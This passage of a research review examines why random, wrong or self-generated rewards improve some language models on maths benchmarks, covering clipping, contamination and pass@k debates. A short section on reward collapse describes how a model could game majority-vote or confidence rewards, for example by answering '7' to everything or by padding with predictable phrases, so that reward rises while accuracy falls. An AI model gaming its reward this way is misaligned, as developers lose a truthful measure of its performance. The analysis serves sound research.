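Dong and colleagues showed their models what happened in each game but gave them no numerical score. Other researchers have instead given a model numerical rewards that contain no information about its answers. If the model still improves, the improvement looks like learning without feedback, because the rewards did not indicate which answers were right.

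In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, under several rewards. The model was tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and solved 49.4% of them before training.

| The program rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
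| Answers that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Answers at random, with a probability of one half | 21.4 points |
| Any answer that contained a filled-in answer box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the rewards were correct.

Random rewards should cancel out on average. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so a reward set by coin toss is as likely to give an answer a negative advantage as a positive one. Even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, this shouldn't favour correct answers, because most of the penalized ones are then correct too. Xiong and colleagues' fixed advantage of 1 favoured short answers, but an advantage that averages zero doesn't favour them on the first update.

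### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues trace the improvement to GRPO's clipping rule. The training program can make several updates with the same batch of answers, and clipping comes into play once the weights have changed. With a limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its old value, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it is 20% below. With random rewards, the average push on a token is therefore

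- upward, if its probability has fallen by more than 20%;
- zero, if it has changed by less than 20%;
- downward, if it has risen by more than 20%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why clipping favours tokens that were already likely. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push its probability up. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

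Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a useful habit to strengthen. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the model would have scored

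0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%

This is a gain of 10 points, about half of the observed gain. The estimate is rough because the model may have used code mostly on problems suited to code.

A change of prompt had a similar effect without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15.0 points, but the same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results, and argue that training should at least outperform a few worked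 examples in the prompt.

Code explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer containing the word "python", rewarding a filled-in answer box stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that training also brought out other useful behaviour, such as repeating text less.

### Is clipping responsible?

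To test the clipping explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. The model no longer improved reliably, although some runs did well by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same model and similar settings, but their runs often improved without clipping, and some got worse with it.

Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping has too little effect to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the unclipped training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction due to clipping. But the unclipped signal is random and tends to cancel over time, so its total effect grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a steady correction grows in proportion to that number. If the whole correction pushed in one direction, it would match noise 17 times its size after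 about 17² ≈ 290 updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps. The correction is unlikely to be that consistent, so the calculation doesn't settle whether clipping matters. The conflicting runs are stronger evidence against clipping as the main cause.

### Contamination

Wu and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, even though the question was incomplete. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and Qwen answered 2% correctly.

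These completions are hard to explain unless the models saw the problems in training. The pattern of gains also suggests that they did. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data, only the correct rewards added more than 4.5 points.

The same test casts doubt on some of Xiong and colleagues' results. Their Qwen2.5-7B model improved without rewards only on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC23. Wu and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21% of the problems in MATH-500, 13% in AIME 2024 and 34% in a set of AMC problems, but only 0.4% in Minerva, one of the three benchmarks where Xiong and colleagues' model did not improve. The gains were small enough to be noise, but if they were real, they may have come partly from memory.

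To remove contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones. Because the answers often had many decimal places, exact matches were too rare to be a useful reward, so they gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

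Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The full formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 gets 1 − 0.2 − 0.001 ≈ 0.8.

With these rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. Training with random rewards was unstable and produced at most small, unreliable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. An inverted reward, which favoured bad answers, made performance collapse.

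Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. But their new problems, unlike those in MATH-500, are long calculations with awkward decimals, and a model that can't run code may have no habit that works well on them. They also report that the model typically gave its tokens a probability of only about 0.5 on the ten-step problems, so the clipping account predicts little improvement there too. A better test would use new word problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH-500.

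### Looking for memorized answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memory in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training it with uninformative or incorrect rewards. They measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average prediction loss. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. During training on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the answers to MATH-500 problems fell, while the perplexity of the full text rose. In Llama, both rose.

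Yan and colleagues then took problems that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treated these as memorized. On those from MATH-500, the trained model scored 98%. When they restored some of the original weights in layers 18 to 20, its score dropped to 86%. The same change left its score on LiveMathBench problems at 70%. They also identified neurons that seemed to help retrieve answers. Weakening those neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4.

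This is good evidence that these layers matter for some of the gains, but weaker evidence that the gains come from memory. A problem can go from wrong to right for many reasons. In the restoration test, the original model scored 78% on the "memorized" MATH-500 problems, so it could already solve many of them before training. Yan and colleagues treat Minerva as contaminated, partly because training changed scores on it so much, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete hardly any of its problems in Wu and colleagues' test. The model may have memorized the answers without the wording, but neither study shows this.

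In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues weakened the neurons only when a classifier flagged a problem as probably memorized. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model solved only after training, and none of the 130 problems in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. The model then failed on 19 of the 128, so the shortcut may account for about 15% of the newly solved problems. For the other 109, the model either doesn't depend on the shortcut or can reach the memorized answer another way.

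### Does a strong model benefit from any reward?

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. Suppose a model samples G answers to a question and n of them are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, correct rewards would push the model towards the correct answers with a total strength of

n · (G − n) / G

Random rewards disrupt this push, and Chen and colleagues calculate the expected loss. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. They conclude that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, which are more likely to improve.

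However, their formula for the expected loss is the same as the formula for the push itself, so random rewards eliminate the entire push on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The loss is also 1.75 if only two of the 16 answers are correct, so by this measure a very weak model loses no more than a strong one. The calculation may help explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why random rewards would improve those models.

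Their experiments give the idea more support. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping. That training run broke down at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker but comes from a possibly contaminated family, did not make similar gains.

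This is their main evidence that the effect extends beyond Qwen, and it rests on one model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. Their other strong example, QwQ-32B, comes from the developers of Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

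### Random rewards on new problems

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems instead of old benchmarks. It trained saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B with either correct or random rewards. Neither helped checkpoints from early in pretraining. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3 points. OLMo-2's developers had followed pretraining with further training on a smaller, selected collection that included task-focused text. For a checkpoint from soon after this stage began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

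The problems were new, so leaked test questions can't easily explain this. But the effect varied widely between runs and checkpoints. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse. Across 12 checkpoints from the later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Random changes to the weights could also produce an average gain, because a model that starts at 13.5% has far more room to rise than to fall.

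Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, provided that nobody uses correctness to make training decisions. Several of their comparisons don't meet this condition because they report the best of many runs, which an experimenter can identify only by grading the answers. The averages don't depend on this selection.

In two further experiments, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint was from just before the later stage and the other from just after it began. The later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points with one set of answers and 4.5 with the other, while the earlier one gained 2.9 and 0.6. The quality of the answers therefore can't explain the whole effect, and the model being trained must matter too.

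Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Random tokens can't teach arithmetic, so the successful run had probably got better at using arithmetic it already knew. They accept that the model may simply have found a more reliable way to produce its answers.

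### Rewards from the model's own output

Developers can also calculate a reward from what the model writes. A *majority-vote* reward gives 1 to each answer that agrees with the most common one and 0 to the rest. Other rewards measure the model's confidence. *Entropy* is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so training can reward low entropy:

entropy = −Σ p · log p

*Self-certainty* measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. With V tokens in the vocabulary, a common definition is

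self-certainty = −(1/V) · Σ log(V · p)

Both are normally averages over all the tokens in an answer. The example below uses three sampled answers to one question and a vocabulary of four tokens, and covers only the token that determines the model's answer.

| Final answer | Probabilities of the four tokens | Majority-vote reward | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
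| 12 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

The majority vote favours 12, while both confidence measures favour 15. GRPO gives the answer 15 an advantage of −1.41 if the reward is the majority vote, and +1.37 if it is negative entropy. None of these calculations uses the correct answer.

A majority vote amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of 64 samples is right about 93% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 4% of the time, and training mostly reinforces the wrong answer. In practice, wrong answers often vary, so the right one can win with less than half of the votes.

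This fits Shao and colleagues' results. Majority-vote rewards brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B within 2 points of the gain from correct rewards, but they did not produce a significant gain in OLMo2-7B, which solved only 9% of the problems before training. Shao and colleagues also tested an existing method that uses the majority vote on the test questions. It worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not help other models.

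Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which rewarding confidence or consistency greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sometimes as much as supervised training did. These studies have the same weakness as the random-reward result, because the model is very sensitive to prompts and has probably seen some of the tests. Chen and colleagues also found that confidence and accuracy don't always rise together. With random rewards and no clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became less confident, as measured by entropy, while its accuracy improved. On harder training problems, a model could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

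### How self-generated rewards can collapse

If the training program recounts the majority vote after each update, the labels change with the model. The model can then earn a perfect reward by answering "7" to every question, and the reward can keep rising as the answers get worse. Shao and colleagues counted the votes once, before training, so a model that always answered "7" would have failed to match most of the labels.

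Confidence rewards have similar loopholes. If the reward penalizes total entropy over the whole answer, an answer of 1,000 tokens scores much better than one of 7,000 with the same entropy per token, and the model may learn to skip its reasoning. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive, but the model can then lower its average by repeating predictable phrases. The reward would rise steadily in all of these cases, so researchers also need to check answer length, variety and accuracy on new problems.

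### New abilities or existing ones?

Training without external reward still uses a reward if it scores the model's own outputs by majority vote or confidence and updates the weights based on those scores. The scores are also feedback whenever agreement or confidence is a sign that an answer is right, even though no person or answer key supplied them. Random rewards contain no information about the quality of an output, so any improvement has to come from the model, its prompts, the training algorithm or the experimenter's choices.

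The gains from random rewards mostly look like elicitation. Placeholder text improved MATH-500 results almost as much as training did, and Mao and colleagues' model improved without reading any real problems. If Wu and colleagues are right about contamination, the model learned something from exposure to the problems and their solutions in pretraining, and the random rewards only made it more likely to reproduce them. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends random rewards as a control that new methods should outperform.

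Self-generated rewards could in principle help a model acquire new abilities, for example if it became reliable on problems it usually gets right and could then solve harder ones. The gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B don't show this, because a prompt can produce much of the same improvement. Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems provide better evidence of acquisition, since the trained model beat the best of 16 attempts by the original. However, the trained model had received accurate feedback on every answer rather than self-generated rewards.

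## What later reward reveals about earlier exposure

When Tolman and Honzik began leaving food in a maze for rats that had explored it without any, the rats showed how much they already knew. Testing a language model before and after reinforcement learning can similarly show what it had already learned from text. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 4 of 64 attempts, then almost every time after training with rewards for correct answers. It wrote those four solutions before it had received any reward, so it must have learned how to solve the problem from predicting text, and the rewards then made it use that ability more often.

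Random rewards seem mostly to bring out abilities a model already has. Researchers disagree about whether accurate rewards do more, and much of the disagreement is over how to measure what the base model could do.

### Counting solutions with pass@k

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. A researcher could draw k answers and check them, but the result would depend heavily on luck. It is better to draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

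pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If 4 of 64 answers are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 60/64, or 6.25%, and pass@8 is 1 − C(60, 8)/C(64, 8), or about 42%. A benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its problems.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. If it could narrow the answer down to 100 equally likely numbers, the figure would be 92%. For math problems, researchers therefore have to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Guessing is much less of a problem in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

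The number of attempts, k, also has no natural upper limit. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would write a correct solution to almost any problem. Saying that a model "can already solve" a problem is therefore meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts.

### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained with GRPO to give correct answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, the GRPO-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model's success rate was about 9 percentage points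 higher than that of its GRPO-trained version.

To check whether the models had guessed, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems. On AIME 2024, it had done so for five of six, excluding a seventh that the researchers couldn't classify. The trained model had similar results, with 23 of 25 and four of six. Yue and colleagues also report that the base models already gave a reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models more efficient at finding solutions but does not give them new ways to reason.

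A lower score at large k doesn't by itself show that a model learned nothing. Training could add a few new solutions while making the model's answers so uniform that it loses more old ones. However, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) notes that the base models could also solve nearly all the problems that Yue and colleagues' trained models solved.

Qwen2.5 models had probably seen many MATH-500 problems in training, so some of their rare successes may be recall of a published solution. Recall would still be learning from exposure, but it would not show that the model had learned to reason. The Llama model, which showed little sign of such contamination in Wu and colleagues' tests, followed the same pattern.

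*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar reversal in Qwen3-14B, where reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

Some gains from reinforcement learning come from teaching the model to answer before it runs out of tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, and reports that such gains are rare. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, so this test tends to overcount new knowledge. That makes the finding that such gains are rare more convincing. But the test also counts any gain on a problem the base model didn't finish as a change in behaviour, and a model might need new knowledge to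 finish some of those problems.

### Problems that reinforcement learning fixed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose the most probable token but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

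| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts, so earlier training had already supplied what it needed. But the problems were not very hard for the model, which solved them in almost a quarter of single attempts. They were included because it had failed them once. The result is little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

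Most of Du and colleagues' other experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. The reward required a correct answer inside a marker. Brief reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that met both conditions from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Training had mainly strengthened features linked to formatting, such as breaks between steps. When the researchers added those features to the original model's activations without any training, 19.2% of its answers met both conditions.

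Putting worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect on GSM8K, raising accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. A better prompt therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on GSM8K, but only about a third of it on MATH-500, the harder test.

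Du and colleagues also found signs that longer training adds some reasoning ability. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, the model answered 49 of 120 problems (40.8%) correctly in any format, up from 36 (30.0%) for the original. With so few problems, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so the 10.8-point gain could be due to chance.

### A few decisions per answer

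Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in the answers the improvement occurred. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 AIME problems while running a GRPO-trained version alongside it. Wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, a program inserted the trained model's token, which happened at about 4% of positions.

| How the answer was written | pass@1 |
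|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The substitutions recovered about 90% of the gain. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain on its own. This part looks like elicitation, because a model can't learn mathematics from one word.

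The rest is harder to classify. Answers written with substitutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 changes per answer, and the program had to consult the trained model at every step to determine what to change. A strong chess player who overruled a weaker one on two moves per game might win most of the games, but that would not show that the weaker player already knew how to win. Simply copying the trained model's habits failed. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when a fixed rule made the base model write "Wait" after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

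With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while the base model with substitutions solved 67.5%. That lead is statistically significant over the trained model but falls just short of significance over the base model. The trained model's answers were much less varied, with 3.2 different openings in 16 answers compared with 15.6 for the base model, so its score with many attempts may understate how useful its choices are. Zhang, Lu and colleagues add that their results do not show that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could never write.

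### Longer training and new combinations

Other experiments suggest that reward can extend what a model can do. *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve, including synthetic tasks on which base models did badly. In another 2025 study, Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, separately, without showing them the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and they could apply this skill to new combinations.

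The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on where it starts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites a study by Bansal and colleagues (2026) that applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from pretraining. This made the model more successful whether it had few attempts or many, whereas the usual method of training on demonstrations before applying reward mostly made its answers more uniform.

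These findings conflict with the claim that reward only ever elicits abilities the base model already has. They are compatible with Yue and colleagues' results if the effect of reward depends on what the base model learned earlier, which is hard to check without knowing exactly what was in its training data.

### Controlling what the model saw first

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on generated text. A program laid out each arithmetic problem as a network of quantities, some calculated from others, and then used a template to turn the network into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty.

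The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations). In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right, so a lucky guess would not raise pass@k.

| Test problems | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of reward |
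|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | Higher pass@128 after reward on problems with 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Higher pass@128 after reward on problems with 11–14 operations |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reward extends a model's abilities only under two conditions. Pretraining must have left the model room to improve at the task, and the rewarded problems must be at the "edge of competence", hard for the model but not out of reach. The second condition makes sense because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

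This may explain the conflicting results. Pretraining data for models such as Qwen2.5 covers standard mathematics heavily, so Yue and colleagues were unlikely to find a gain at large k. The improvement on the longest problems in the controlled study is hard to describe as elicitation. The model had learned the individual operations from text, but with reward it learned to carry out longer chains of them than its pretraining data contained.

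In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied earlier exposure and kept the reward the same. For one kind of story, pretraining included problems of every length, from 2 to 20 operations. For a second kind, it included only the simplest problems, with two operations, and the researchers varied how common these were. All the models then received rewards on problems of every length in both kinds of story.

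When the second kind of story made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models did not learn from reward how to solve its problems. At 1%, they did, even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Correct solutions to easier problems mostly reused structures from the first kind of story's solutions, while more of the structures were new on harder problems.

This design is close to that of the maze experiments, because the reward was the same and only the earlier exposure differed. It also includes an unexposed control, which studies of reinforcement learning usually lack. However, the "sparse" exposure of 1% was still 100 million of 10 billion tokens, which is a great deal of practice. The failure at 0.1% may also depend on the method. If the models almost never solved a problem in the second kind of story, there were almost no successes to reward. Easier problems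 or partial credit might then have helped.

The researchers also tested *mid-training*, a stage of further prediction on selected text between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the same total computation, mid-training on problems with 11–14 operations and then using reward beat using reward alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Mid-training with a little reward gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations, while problems with 15–20 operations benefited from more reward. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers added another 4 to 5 points to pass@1 on the longer problems.

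The models were tiny by current standards, and their pretraining data consisted entirely of worked problems. In ordinary text, the skills that a task combines are harder to identify and may appear in forms less useful for solving problems.

### Predicting the gain from the base model

If earlier training limits what reward can do, researchers should be able to predict the gain from reward by testing the model beforehand. Qu proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete correct solution and how well it performs each component skill when told exactly what to do.

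To test them, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns 82134 into 12134. Qu trained three small models on different examples of these operations, then rewarded all of them for solving problems that combined F and G. The table shows pass@64 on 150 held-out combinations before and after reward.

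| Examples in earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
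| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

Nine models solved at least one held-out problem before reward, and all nine improved after it. Of the nine that solved none, eight stayed at zero. The exception was Gemma after training on F and G separately. Qu checked this model's training records and found that before reward it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. After reward, it solved half of the held-out problems within 64 attempts.

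The result makes the dispute partly a matter of definition. A researcher who tested Gemma on the held-out problems would have said that it couldn't do the task until reward taught it, while one who looked at the training problems could say that reward amplified something the model already had. Both descriptions fit, but a rise from a handful of successes to half of the test problems is much larger than the change in reliability that Du and colleagues found on GSM8K.

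The second measurement, which tested the component skills separately, was less useful. The two Qwen models could perform F and G separately with near-perfect accuracy but learned nothing from reward. Models trained on F and 300 combinations almost always failed at G alone, but they used it correctly in some full solutions and improved with reward. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing the component skills improves the prediction.

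### Feedback inherited from other models

A base model's abilities can be credited to exposure only if its earlier training involved no reward. That training was free of reward in the sense that nobody scored the model's own output, but many current base models have trained on worked solutions and on text written by other models, which may have been trained with reward.

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train one model to solve mathematics problems, has it write a million solutions, discards the wrong ones and adds the rest to a second model's pretraining data. The second model trains on them with ordinary prediction loss. If it then solves a hard problem in 4 of 64 attempts, it learned to do so from exposure, but feedback on the first model may have improved the solutions it learned from.

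Yue and colleagues found evidence that a model can gain abilities from another model's output. Training on a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems a model solved, which reinforcement learning had not done. One of their coding comparisons starts from a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The Qwen model's performance with many attempts therefore can't be credited to learning without feedback.

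The word "Alright" may be another trace of inherited text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that describes it as a cue from Qwen3's training data. Textbooks rarely begin a solution with "Alright, I have this problem", but chatbots that reason in writing often do. The base model may have learned from another model's answers to associate this opening with careful reasoning, though this is a guess.

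Mid-training, which often uses selected or instruction-style text, can have a similar effect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest it is one reason Qwen models respond to reward much better than Llama models. They cite a 2025 study, led by a different Wang, in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning text did about as well after reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models.

Inherited feedback weakens the claim that a base model's abilities can arise without feedback to any model, but not the conclusion that the base model had them before anyone rewarded it. The controlled study avoids this problem because a program generated the training problems and their solutions, although all the solutions were correct. To test the claim on ordinary text, researchers could use a model such as TypewriterLM, whose training data ends in 1913. They could measure its pass@k on simple problems, reward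 it for correct answers, and see whether it improves in the same way as models trained on other models' output.
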